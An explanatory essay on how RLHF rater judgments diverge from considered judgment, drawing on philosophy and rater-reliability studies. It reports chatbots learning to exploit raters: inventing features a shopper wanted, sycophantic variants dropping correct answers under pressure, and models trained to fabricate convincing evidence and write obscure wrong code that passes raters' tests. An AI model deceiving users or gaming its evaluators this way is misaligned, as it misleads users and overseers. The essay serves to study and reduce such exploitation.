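# Moving human ratings of AI toward considered judgment: time, information, discussion and hindsight

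## Quick approval and reflective judgment

Companies that build AI chatbots train them partly on human ratings. A rater, who may be an ordinary user or a hired annotator, rates an answer or picks the better of two, and training then makes the model write more of what raters liked. Most of these ratings express quick approval, a judgment made immediately from what the rater sees and feels. People often withdraw that approval after a night's sleep, a look at the facts or a month of living with the result. Reflective judgment is what the rater would conclude with enough relevant facts, time and thought. Nobody can observe it directly, so any rating a company can collect is a proxy, and some proxies are much better than others.

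Suppose a shopper wants a television with 8K resolution (a very sharp picture) and asks a shop's chatbot which of three sets has it. The chatbot can read the specifications, but she can't. It tells her that two of the sets have 8K, when in fact neither does. She gives the conversation top marks, buys one of the two, and finds at home that it doesn't have 8K.

The false claim came from a small language model that Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, had trained on ratings given straight after such conversations. A larger language model played the customers and gave the ratings, so the experiment is good evidence of what this training does to a chatbot but weaker evidence of how actual shoppers rate. As training went on, the ratings rose while the simulated shoppers' purchases got worse.

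### How training makes a small error large

The usual way of training on ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes a pipeline that comes down to three steps:

1. Raters compare different outputs by some criterion, such as which is more helpful. Where several raters judged the same output, the company combines their verdicts, for instance by majority.
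2. The company trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those verdicts. The reward model can then score any output, including ones that no person has ever read.
3. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

Direct Preference Optimization, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons. Any flaws in the comparisons still affect the chatbot.

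Many rater mistakes do little harm. If one rater is grumpy and another generous, their errors largely cancel over thousands of comparisons. Errors that raters make consistently don't cancel. Suppose, with invented numbers, that raters who can't check a specification give one star more to an answer that claims a feature than to an answer that admits the feature is missing. Before training, the chatbot falsely claims the feature in one answer out of fifty. The error averages two hundredths of a star across all its answers, and anyone who compared the ratings with the truth would call these raters excellent.

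Once training starts, the false claim earns a full star every time and takes no effort to write, whereas finding the shopper a better television is hard, and impossible if no set in the shop has the feature. By the end of training, the claim may appear in every answer. The average error would then be fifty times as large, even though no rater has become worse at the job.

A model exploits the rater when it raises its rating through a weakness in the rater or the procedure, without improving the judgment the rater would reach on reflection. This can happen without any plan to deceive, because training reinforces whatever behavior scored well.

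Liang and colleagues trace the weakness to forecasting. Someone who rates advice on the spot gives a foresight rating, which depends on a guess about what will follow from the advice. That guess rests partly on beliefs the advice has just created, so a chatbot can raise its score either by giving better advice or by making the user's beliefs more optimistic. Liang and colleagues see this as a case of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops measuring well once people aim at it. They call the typical result "positive illusion", in which the chatbot invents or exaggerates good features and plays down or omits bad ones.

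### What counts as a considered opinion

If the shopper's praise was not her considered opinion, we need to say what would make an opinion considered. Philosophers have worked on that question for a long time, mostly for other purposes.

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls (1951) wanted a reasonable way to settle conflicts of interest, and needed to know whose judgments to start from. He began with competent judges, people of normal intelligence who know the facts of the case, look for reasons on both sides, take account of their own biases and can imagine having the interests at stake. He deliberately did not define them by their conclusions, because he hoped to learn from those conclusions. He then listed seven conditions for counting their judgments as considered, five of which apply almost unchanged to rating AI outputs. The judge has nothing to fear from the verdict,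 has nothing to gain by it, has inquired carefully into the facts and feels sure, and competent judges in other places and times reach the same verdict on similar cases.

Ordinary annotation practice can violate these conditions without anyone noticing. Coyne reports that when OpenAI hired annotators for InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF, it tended to reject applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. This gives applicants a reason to guess what the researchers think.

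By 1971 Rawls had reduced the conditions for considered judgment to the ability, the opportunity and the desire to decide correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* cautions that a person can meet all three and still be confidently, grossly wrong, and that considered judgments remain open to revision. It also notes that Joseph Raz disagreed with Rawls about discarding hesitant judgments. If they are weak, reflection will probably weed them out anyway, and that is no reason to ignore them at the start. A rating procedure that discards every "not sure" may therefore lose some of its best information.

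Rawls was thinking about justice between people. For the shopper's problem, which concerns her own good, a closer source is a family of theories on which a person's good is what she would want if she were fully informed. Loeb (1995) illustrates the intuition behind them with an example in which his desire to see a certain man hanged would vanish once he learned that the man was the defence attorney and not the accused.

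Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, develops this idea with an example. Lonnie, a traveller abroad, feels miserable and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make this worse. Railton then imagines Lonnie-Plus, who is Lonnie with complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings and no flaws in his reasoning about means. He asks what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want if he were to find himself in Lonnie's place, and the answer is clear fluids. This may differ from what Lonnie-Plus wants for himself, since he has no use for more information, for example. Railton adds that the facts about Lonnie's condition make the fluids good for him and explain Lonnie-Plus's wish, rather than the wish making the fluids good. If that is right, a careful rating measures something independent of the rating, and it can be wrong.

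Richard Brandt's version, from his 1979 book *A Theory of the Good and the Right*, is less demanding. He considers a desire rational if it survives criticism by logic and the *available* facts, which people should bring to mind repeatedly, vividly and at a suitable time. Reflective judgment is closer to Brandt's version because it requires "enough" relevant facts rather than all the facts, since no rating procedure can consult someone as fully informed as Lonnie-Plus.

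Railton also noted a measurement problem in a footnote. Giving people information may change them, and so change what we set out to measure. Even reflecting on their preferences can do this. A shopper who spends an hour learning about display panels may come to care about contrast ratios, which she had never heard of before. It is then unclear whether her second rating corrects her first or reflects new preferences.

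### Whether there is one such judgment to find

Sobel (1994) pushed that worry much further in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calling the full-information approach unworkable. Judging a life properly may take knowledge that comes only from living it, so the informed adviser would have to live each of the lives she compares. Gwern's forum summary *Against utilitarianism* sets out the options Sobel considered. If the adviser lives the lives in series and remembers each one, she no longer experiences the next the way the person whose life it is does. If she forgets each life before the next begins, her separate verdicts may conflict. Murphy (1999) quotes a deeper point, that the limits full information removes help to shape our capacity to value things.

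Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, also doubted that anyone could take a bird's-eye view of their possible lives. A review by Norlin (1995) describes Rosati's example of someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. A normal person must already have a certain character to appreciate either life from within. An adviser who could fully appreciate both would be so changeable that she had no character left from which to prefer one. Rosati also argued that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. For example, an adviser may feel the discomfort of friends whose faults a person keeps pointing out, but if that person lacks empathy, they may not care what the adviser recommends.

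Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is vexing to imagine, not that one is impossible. He also points out that both arguments apply to accounts that demand *all* the information, and mostly don't apply to those that define "informed" as knowing what this person is capable of knowing. Murphy likewise thinks that a more modest information condition might avoid the objections. Gwern's summary also includes Stephen Campbell's reply that a ranking of lives can be accurate without being perfectly precise. Railton accepted that several options may be equally best, which he saw as pluralistic and not a problem. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton’s Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, argues that the theory will struggle to meet all its aims at once.

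For rating AI outputs, the modest version looks good enough most of the time. Checking whether a television has 8K, for example, doesn't require a person to survey the lives she could lead. The objections matter when the advice is about how to live, such as whether to leave a marriage or give up a career, because taking the advice may leave her with different standards for judging it than she would have had otherwise.

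A separate criticism comes from economics. Behavioural economists often treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what people would have chosen had they reasoned correctly. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object that this assumes a rational agent inside each of us, trapped in a psychological shell. Thoma (2020), discussing Sugden's book, calls the critique powerful. The same objection applies to a designer who thinks that an extra minute lets the rater's *true* preference come out.

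Defenders usually answer that they need no inner agent, and this seems right. A claim about what someone would conclude under stated conditions describes a disposition, like the claim that sugar would dissolve in water. In *On the Econ within* (2016), a reply to the philosopher Daniel Hausman, Infante and his co-authors accept that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they attack. But part of the criticism still holds. Sometimes a rater has no settled opinion until the procedure produces one, and an equally careful procedure could have produced a different one. So a designer has to state the conditions (which facts, how much time, whose arguments) and shouldn't assume that all good procedures lead to the same conclusion.

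Even so, the shopper's first rating was wrong. She asked for 8K and didn't get it, and we can see that without a theory of the inner self.

### Facts, thought and results

A quick rating can be wrong because the rater lacks facts, hasn't thought enough, or can't yet see the results. The shopper lacked a fact that the chatbot had. A rater who approves an essay whose second paragraph contradicts its fourth has all the information he needs but hasn't thought it through. A man who rates a plan for paying off his debts may have read all of it and thought hard, but he can't know whether it will work until some months have passed.

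It helps to find out which of these is missing before choosing a remedy. The specification sheet would have settled the matter for the shopper in seconds, while an extra hour of thought would hardly have helped unless she spent it looking up the television elsewhere. The debtor needs to give a hindsight rating, which he does after seeing what followed, either in reality or in a simulation. The simulation comes from a world model, which predicts what would happen after a given action.

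| Remedy | What it adds | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| More time | Thought | Facts the rater can't look up; results |
| More information, including help from an AI | Facts | The effort to use them; results |
| Discussion among raters | Other people's reasons, and facts that only some raters hold | Facts that no rater holds; results |
| Rating after real outcomes | Results | Thought about whether the advice or plain luck produced them |
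| Rating after simulated outcomes | Predicted results | Whatever the world model gets wrong |

The approval gap is the difference between a quick rating and a more considered rating of the same output. A company can measure this gap, but not how far a rating is from the reflective judgment. Whether a smaller gap means a better rating depends on the kind of question the rater is answering.

### Questions with an answer and questions without one

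Some questions, such as whether a television has 8K resolution or a medication dose is correct, have answers that don't depend on what anyone thinks. For others, the only standard is judgment, as when someone asks whether a poem is good or a eulogy strikes the right tone.

Coyne distinguishes three roles that raters play in different tasks, and argues that companies seldom make clear which one they intend. Under *extension*, raters stand in for the designers, who don't have time to judge every case and may overrule any rater they think is mistaken. Under *evidence*, raters tell the designers something they didn't know, about a fact or about what a community believes. Under *authority*, a representative group of raters settles the matter because of who they are, rather like a small legislature. He would use evidence for the medication dose, extension for whether a chatbot should sound excited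 or neutral, and authority for whether it should take a stand on a political controversy.

The purpose of a more careful rating depends on the raters' role. If raters extend the designers' judgment, care should bring them closer to what the designers would have said. If they supply evidence, care should make them right more often. If they have authority, asking for care is more delicate, because a company that keeps only the verdicts it judges well considered has quietly gone back to using raters to extend its designers' judgment. Coyne holds that extension and authority can't be combined, because filtering raters by the designers' standards destroys the independence that gave them standing.

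The raters' role also affects how reassuring their agreement is. Rawls counted agreement among competent judges as part of what makes a judgment considered. Coyne accepts agreement as a sign of quality when raters are trying to identify a fact or the designers' wishes. He thinks it is the wrong test when they represent a divided public, because their disagreement may be what the company needed to learn about. If raters all agree on the medication dose after a discussion, that is probably good news, but if they all agree about the eulogy, the cause could be insight or one persuasive person in the room.

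David Enoch, quoted in Gwern's summary, uses a watch to show how the two kinds of question differ. We keep a watch's battery charged because the time is independent of the reading, and a good battery keeps the two matched. If the reading *made* it the time, we would not have that reason to care about the battery. In the television case, a designer can give some raters more information, then check the set to see whether they were right more often. The designer has no comparable check for the eulogy. He can ask the raters again next week, or ask the family or people who have written many eulogies, but he will only get more judgments. If the slow rating differs from the quick one, he may have reasons to trust the slow one, such as the rater having read the whole eulogy, but he cannot measure whether it was correct.

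Questions about what a community finds offensive fall in between. Whether something is offensive depends entirely on people's attitudes, but researchers can measure those attitudes with a decent survey and check a rater's guess against the results.

Many outputs call for more than one kind of judgment. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions, with a pipeline for each. For a eulogy, one rater might check names and dates against the family's records, while other raters judge whether it does the dead man justice.

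## Finding out how far quick ratings are from considered ones

Doubling the time raters spend roughly doubles what a company pays them, and waiting for real outcomes can delay the data for months. That money or time is wasted if the quick ratings were already fine, or if they were wrong for a reason the remedy doesn't address. A trial on a few hundred outputs costs much less, and it can show how often raters change their minds, in which direction and why.

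The trial should include outputs on which quick and considered ratings are likely to differ, such as claims raters can't check, advice whose effects come later, and answers that agree with the user. A random sample of easy questions will reveal little about the difference, because people will mostly like correct answers whether they rate them quickly or carefully.

### Asking the same rater again

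The simplest test needs only the raters a company already has.

1. Raters judge a set of outputs in the usual way.
2. A few days later, the same raters judge some of those outputs again without seeing their earlier verdicts. A random half of them work under exactly the same conditions as before.
3. The other half get whatever the company is thinking of buying, such as ten minutes per output instead of one.
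4. The company compares how the verdicts changed in the two halves.

The half whose conditions stay the same is worth paying for, because people change their minds for no visible reason, and without that half nobody can tell how much of the change came from the extra time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of chatbot answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT themselves. Ten of them came back three days later and judged 75 of the pairs again. They preferred the same answer in 68% of cases. The figure was 74% where they had first called one answer much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better. Ten people is a tiny sample, and the scale also offered "about the same", so some of the changes may not have been reversals. Still, if a company gave its raters more time and a third of their verdicts changed, just as many might have changed without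 the extra time.

Counting changed verdicts can also mislead in the other direction. Suppose a rater has a usual answer for each pair and gives it four times out of five. Two quick verdicts agree when both are usual or both are unusual, which happens with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, the same as the figure above. Now suppose extra time makes the rater fully consistent, so the careful verdict is always the usual one. Quick and careful verdicts then differ in only 20% of pairs, whereas two quick verdicts differ in 32%. Fewer verdicts change with extra time than with a second quick rating, even though the extra time removed all the inconsistency.

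When raters get more time, the direction in which their verdicts change is more informative than the number that change. If twenty verdicts in a hundred change, ten towards the more flattering answer and ten away from it, the extra time has only removed noise, and averaging several quick raters might do that more cheaply. If eighteen of the twenty move away from the flattering answer, the quick ratings have a consistent bias, which a model in training can exploit.

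For routine use, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least twenty other items before each repeat. In their example, 500 repeats at 50 cents each add $250 to a $5,000 job. They also suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater to judge how consistent that person is, but that looks like too few for choices between two answers. With twenty repeats, a rater's true agreement rate could easily be 20 percentage points higher or lower than the measured one, so a rater who clicks at random may look much like an ordinary one. The agreement rate pooled across all raters is far more reliable.

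A rater can give the same rating twice and be wrong both times. The television shopper from the previous section, for example, would probably have praised the chatbot again the next morning if the television hadn't arrived yet. In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), people and a language model each annotated the same 50 research papers twice. The model was more consistent between rounds than the people were, but the paper warns that a model can repeat the same bias every time.

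### Asking what is wanted now and what helps later

Another test changes the question raters are asked. The company randomly assigns raters to two groups and shows both the same pairs of answers. One group says which answer it would prefer, and the other says which would serve the person better in the long run. If the second group favors different answers, quick approval probably leaves out something raters themselves consider important.

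A third group should get the first question reworded without changing its meaning, because wording alone can move ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues examined harm ratings for three pairs of requests that differed only in phrasing. In 16.7% of cases, the same rater's two scores were more than 30 points apart on a 100-point scale. One rater gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to the same request worded in other technical terms. If rewording the first question moves ratings as much as asking the long-run question does, we have learned nothing from asking the long-run question.

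In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this test on answers to personal questions, such as whether to quit a job. They call an answer oracular if it gives the user an interpretation, a decision or a script. A less oracular answer gives information or support and leaves the judging to the user. They retrained four small models with Direct Preference Optimization to be less oracular, then recruited 200 people and kept 198. Each person saw ten pairs of answers, each pair with one answer from the original model and one from the retrained model. One group chose the answer they would prefer. The other group was asked to imagine wanting to think the matter through and interpret it for themselves, and to choose the answer that better suited that aim.

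The first group picked the less oracular answer 46% of the time. The second group, who were told to imagine wanting their own interpretation, picked it 53% of the time, so they still chose the oracular answer in nearly half the pairs.

This may be because some raters saw little difference between the answers. Others may have found the retrained answers worse, since a reward model also gave the lowest quality scores to the models that had become least oracular. But Cheng and colleagues had kept only pairs in which an AI judge found the retrained answer less oracular, and their second question named the goal those answers were meant to serve, both of which should have made a shift easier to find. The 53% is also only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and that calculation seems to treat each person's ten choices as independent. The difference between the groups is better supported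 than the claim that the second group had a real majority for either kind of answer.

Different people answered the two questions, so the seven points are a net shift. Many raters might have switched in opposite directions and cancelled each other out, or only a few might have switched at all. The study can't show how much any one person's considered view differs from their quick one.

Even so, a shift of this size could matter, because training can turn a small but consistent preference into a habit. A reward model that learned the first group's average preference would push a chatbot towards oracular answers, and one that learned the second group's would push it slightly the other way. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift as small as seven points, a company needs about 800 choices under each wording, and more if each person makes several.

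Asking the same people both questions gives a more precise comparison. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) did this in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, using replies to people who had described their problems on Reddit. They trained a small model to vary its approach and sometimes challenge the person or just give practical help, because current chatbots tend to reassure everyone. Then 159 raters with experience of giving advice ranked replies from four versions of the model twice, first by what the advice seeker would want now, and then by what would help that person make progress even if it was less comforting.

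The version that had done best in earlier automated tests outranked the original model 49.5% of the time on the immediate question and 56.3% on the longer-run one, a gap of 6.8 points (95% interval 2.7 to 11.0).

An earlier study by the same team suggests that raters weren't simply rewarding tough advice because the question included the words "even if it is less comforting". The study included models trained to imitate human replies from Reddit, which pushed back more but often became cynical. Its 178 raters ranked these models above the original only about a quarter of the time, whichever question they were answering, including the one about the long run.

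The longer-run ranking is still a foresight rating, like the shopper's, though it looks further ahead. The raters read about other people's problems, and nobody followed up to see what happened to those people. Another reason to doubt the ranking is that the raters scored the favored version 0.21 points higher for potential harm on a seven-point scale, although AI judges had predicted less harm. A model trained on the long-run question might learn to sound bracing, much as today's models learn to sound kind. Checking the forecast requires follow-up ratings from people who have used the advice.

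### Checking raters against a known answer

Where a question has a right answer, a company can measure error directly.

1. It collects questions whose answers it can establish independently, such as specifications, sums or code that it can run.
2. For each question it prepares right and wrong answers, some warm and some blunt.
3. Raters judge them as they normally would, without seeing the reference answer.
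4. The company counts how often they prefer a wrong answer, and checks whether warmth explains it.
5. Some of the raters who erred then get the reference, while others get only more time.

If raters correct themselves when shown the reference, they lacked facts, but if they need only more time, they already had the facts and hadn't thought them through.

A study of sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users and flattering them, illustrates why it helps to vary warmth separately. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) used written instructions to create objective, mildly sycophantic and strongly sycophantic versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini, and compared them with a baseline that got no such instructions. All four answered questions from TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, while a simulated user repeatedly pressed for a wrong answer. At the end of these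 conversations, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6%, the mildly sycophantic version 44.7% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%. On a general knowledge test without any pressure, all four scored between 53% and 55%, so the instructions barely changed the model's general knowledge but greatly changed how often it kept to correct answers under pressure.

Naveed and Fain then randomly assigned 200 people to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, with one version each. On five-point scales, the objective version averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strong flatterer. It averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the baseline. On these measures, the baseline didn't differ significantly from either flatterer. A company would be unlikely to notice from ratings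 like these that its chatbot was becoming a strong flatterer.

A separate group of 198 people used the four versions to get feedback on two emails, one about the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours. People who used the objective version added about 15 words on average, compared with 9 for the baseline, but an AI grader found no significant difference in quality between the final emails from the four versions.

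As Naveed and Fain acknowledge, the study doesn't show that people prefer an AI that tells them falsehoods. They measured accuracy on questions with right answers, but approval in discussions of contested policy, so nobody rated a false answer against a true one. They also didn't separate agreement from tone. If people minded only the bluntness, the company can ask the model to disagree more kindly, which is much cheaper than giving every rater better information.

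Raters who reliably spot a wrong sum may still fall for a glib eulogy, and no reference answer would reveal it.

### Ratings with no judgment behind them

All three tests assume that the rater has a view to measure. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that raters always do. They draw on survey research going back to Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people asked the same political question at different times often gave almost unrelated answers. Many of them apparently had no opinion and answered anyway, perhaps to be polite or to avoid looking ignorant.

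Ghafouri and colleagues arrange ratings on a spectrum from non-attitudes, through constructed preferences, to genuine preferences. Non-attitudes carry no information about what the rater values. In PRISM, a public set of chatbot ratings, one rater gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions to an exchange in which someone said "Hello" and the chatbot replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?". Constructed preferences are ones people put together on the spot from whatever comes to mind. Another rater gave 87 and later 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because the reply looked balanced the first time and evasive the second. Genuine preferences usually stay the same over time and under rewording, fit with the rater's other views and predict what the rater does. Some ratings don't reflect preferences for a simpler reason, such as that the rater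 didn't read the answer.

The researchers sorted 44 cases in which a rater had given the same exchange scores at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement errors and 1 as a genuine but unsettled view. Because they picked only inconsistent ratings, the counts don't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings overall. The sorting also depended on the researchers' sense of whether anyone could care about the content.

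In the PluriHarms dataset, people rated how harmful various requests to an AI would be. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the more inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests. The remaining raters also scored requests about 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale, so a company that kept only their ratings would probably get a more cautious chatbot.

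Whether it would get a *better* one is unclear. Inconsistency here meant how widely a rater's scores varied across different requests on one theme, compared with how much that rater's scores varied in general. It didn't measure whether raters changed their minds about the same request. Someone who gives 95 to everything about self-injury therefore looks more consistent than someone who separates a worried parent's question from a request for methods, so the filter may remove some of the most careful readers. In simulated panels of five, using only the consistent raters flipped 17 verdicts, and using only the *inconsistent* ones flipped 11. The choice of raters clearly affects the verdicts, but no reference answer showed that the new ones were right, and the paper leaves open whether such filtering improves a reward model. Screening raters in advance by age, education, politics or personality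 wouldn't help much either, because these hardly predicted who was inconsistent.

More time can correct a hasty judgment, and more facts can correct one based on a mistake, but neither can recover a judgment that the rater never formed. A rater who spent an hour thinking about "Hi there!" might arrive at a firm score, but only by forming an opinion during that hour. When there is something to think about, as with the role model question, deliberation may help an unsettled view firm up. The result can be worth having, as long as the company treats it as a new judgment and doesn't claim that the quick rating was an early version of it. For items such as greetings, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest dropping them or asking only whether the reply is acceptable. A "no preference" button would also help.

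One pattern can have several causes, so the table also lists what to rule out before buying the remedy.

| Pattern found | Probably missing | Rule out first |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts change on repeat, about equally in both directions | Thought, or any real preference | Items that give nobody anything to prefer |
| Verdicts are steady but wrong, and raters correct them on seeing the reference | Facts | A dislike of the right answer's tone |
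| Verdicts are wrong, and raters correct them when given only more time | Thought | Raters who looked up the answer in the extra time |
| Preferences shift when the question turns to the long run | Results | A shift just as large from a harmless rewording |
| Each rater is steady, but raters disagree with each other | Other people's reasons | Different readings of a word such as "helpful" |
| Verdicts hardly move and match the reference | Probably nothing | New weaknesses that appear only after training, which need a separate audit |

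## Giving raters more time

Some raters have every fact they need and still judge badly because they stop reading halfway, skip a check or go with their first impression. The obvious remedy is more time, which a company can give them in several ways.

A longer time limit, such as ten minutes instead of three, is meant for raters who run out of time partway through a check. Someone reviewing a program, for example, may need the extra minutes to run it on awkward inputs.

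With no time limit, raters can spend thirty seconds on a simple reply and an hour on a contract. But raters paid a fixed sum per item earn more by hurrying, so they may not take the extra time.

A forced delay stops raters from submitting a verdict until some time has passed, such as twenty seconds or a night. The delay is meant to let first impressions fade, such as a favorable one left by a warm opening line. But a rater who spends the delay looking at his phone may submit the same verdict he would have submitted without it.

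In a second look, raters see their earlier verdicts and can change them. This should catch slips and contradictions, such as preferring answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The repeat test in the previous section hid the earlier verdicts because it was meant to measure inconsistency, whereas a second look is meant to correct it.

### What careful reading adds

A reading test gives some idea of how much time can matter. For *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) hired writers to set four-option multiple-choice questions on stories and articles of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words. Some people could study the question and options for as long as they liked, but then had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and 5 more to choose. They got 48.2% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Others read the whole text before answering, with no time limit, and their answers matched the accepted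 one 91.2% of the time.

Much of this gap was by design, because writers earned bonuses for questions that most timed readers got wrong and most untimed readers got right. The untimed readers' votes also helped decide which answer counted as correct, which inflates their score. But untimed readers also did well when their votes didn't affect the answer key. Pang and colleagues gave 367 of the questions to new readers, and the majority answer among three of them was right 93.5% of the time.

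The timed readers also improved with practice, from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, probably because they found better ways to search. A company whose hurried raters make mistakes should therefore check whether they are just new to the job.

With bonuses, the untimed readers earned about 73 cents per question, only a little more than twice the timed readers' rate of about 33 cents. The untimed readers spent 50 to 60 minutes on each text but answered twenty questions about it, which spread the cost of the reading. Companies could save money in the same way by having each rater judge many answers about one long document.

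The wrong options in this test were tempting but came with no arguments in their favor, whereas raters of AI outputs often face a confident explanation of why the wrong answer is right.

### When training rewards a convincing argument

Wen, Zhong and colleagues studied that problem with the same reading questions in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They cut each question to two options, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and had a model choose one and argue for it. A second model tried to solve programming problems in Python. Both models had about seven billion parameters, which is small by today's standards.

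The researchers trained the models with reinforcement learning in three setups that differed in where the score came from:

- In the first reading setup, the reward model had learned from people's verdicts on arguments about questions of this kind. Those people had no time limit.
- In the second, the reward model had learned from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts.
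- In the programming setup, a program scored if it passed the two simplest tests in a standard set. This imitated raters in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The score tracked raters' verdicts almost as well as one rater's verdicts tracked another's (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program, and could run it and write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

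| Setup | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on untimed verdicts | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved in any setup. The last two columns cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increase can't have come from the model failing different questions.

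Raters didn't put in less effort either. They used all three minutes on the reading questions for both versions of the model. On programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

After training, the reading model made up more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The programming model's wrong programs became harder to read, so raters relied on running tests, which the programs often passed. One wrong program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its layout was clear enough for raters to find the mistake.

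The first row of the table is the most relevant to giving raters more time, because its reward model was trained on judgments from people with no time limit. The study can't establish whether unlimited time prevents exploitation. The untimed raters may have believed some bad arguments, and the reward model may have learned to favor those arguments. Or the raters may have judged well, but the reward model reproduced their judgments poorly and the chatbot exploited its errors. The people who judged the final answers also had only three minutes, so the arguments that fooled them might not have fooled someone with half an hour.

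Comparing the first two rows doesn't settle the question, because the two reward models learned from different kinds of questions as well as from people working under different conditions. A better experiment would train one reward model on three-minute verdicts and another on untimed verdicts about the same arguments, then train a chatbot on each. Timed and untimed raters would both judge the chatbots' arguments. If untimed raters rejected arguments that the "untimed" reward model had scored highly, the fault would lie in how the model copied the raters' judgment. If untimed raters also accepted wrong answers, more time alone would not have been enough.

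In an appendix, Wen and colleagues report a useful comparison in which they trained the models to be correct. They rewarded the reading model only for choosing the right answer and the programming model only for passing every test. Raters then judged the results on 160 of the original 250 questions. The models became more correct, but approval rose only slightly or fell. Raters' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than under the flawed scores. The models therefore seem to have learned to mislead because of the flawed scores, not because of reinforcement learning itself.

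Still, the accuracy of the score was not the only thing that changed in this comparison. The reading model was no longer rewarded for a good argument, so its arguments were generally unconvincing and often left raters unsure. With programs, there was no separate argument to neglect, and raters became more confident, with their confidence better matching whether the programs were correct. The result for programs is more encouraging, though few companies have a complete set of tests for the work they want done.

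A longer time limit would probably reduce the exploitation for some faults. The misleading programs that students judged typically survived three to five tests, and with an hour instead of ten minutes a student might write twenty, including some with large or strange inputs. A model trained on those verdicts would gain much less from a program that fails the sixth test, but it could still gain from one whose fault takes two hours to find. More time will push the model towards correct programs if they are easier to write than programs with such well-hidden faults. If they are harder to write, the model may learn to hide its faults better. An AI critic or a debate between models might also find the fault faster than a rater working alone.

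### What raters do with the time

Raters often don't read everything, even when they could take longer. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text so that people had to move the mouse over it to read. Each of 300 people compared ten pairs of chatbot replies, and three people judged each of the 1,000 pairs. The researchers told the raters to read carefully and let them re-read anything.

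Raters rarely skipped words at the beginning of a reply but skipped more and more towards the end. They also skipped more of the reply they rejected, about 22 words on average compared with 16 in the one they chose. Skipping the rest of a reply that starts with nonsense is often sensible, since it seldom improves, but raters may also be more likely to miss a false claim in the last paragraph than in the first.

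People re-read something in 54% of the comparisons, most often the reply they ended up choosing. When they re-read anything, they finished on the chosen reply 74% of the time. De Langis and colleagues suggest that they were confirming their choice. If so, they used some of this re-reading to reassure themselves, when another look at the rejected reply might have changed their minds.

Raters who agreed with each other were more likely to re-read, while those who disagreed were more likely to go back and forth between the two replies. Raters who disagreed also read more slowly, taking 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315.

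These figures don't show that re-reading improves judgment or that slow reading damages it. Nobody assigned people to read quickly or slowly, and a hard pair could easily cause both slow reading and disagreement. Agreement also doesn't show that ratings are accurate, since three raters can miss the same false claim. The blurred screen also slowed people down, which may have changed how they read.

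Even so, reading behavior could help a company decide where to spend its money. It could send the pairs on which raters hesitated to someone with a longer time limit, instead of doubling the time for every item. It should also send some of the pairs that looked easy, because every rater might accept a false claim without hesitating. de Langis and colleagues also suggest asking comprehension questions about the later part of each reply, which would give raters a reason to read that far.

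### Letting raters reconsider

A second look can give raters something specific to think about. Some of the best evidence that this helps comes from economists who study choices between gambles. People often choose inconsistently, and researchers can detect this without deciding which choice is right.

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. Some questions offered the same gamble in different forms, for example, once as a chain of two chance events and once with the overall chances already worked out. When a student chose differently in the two forms, the researchers showed the student both choices on one screen. They asked whether it made sense for the choices to be the same or different, and let the student change one, both or neither.

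Benjamin and colleagues cite Railton, whose traveller Lonnie appeared in the first section, as one of the philosophers behind this approach. They assume that people's choices tell us more about their good when they have thought harder and made fewer errors. They accept that this may not always hold when conditions are far from ideal.

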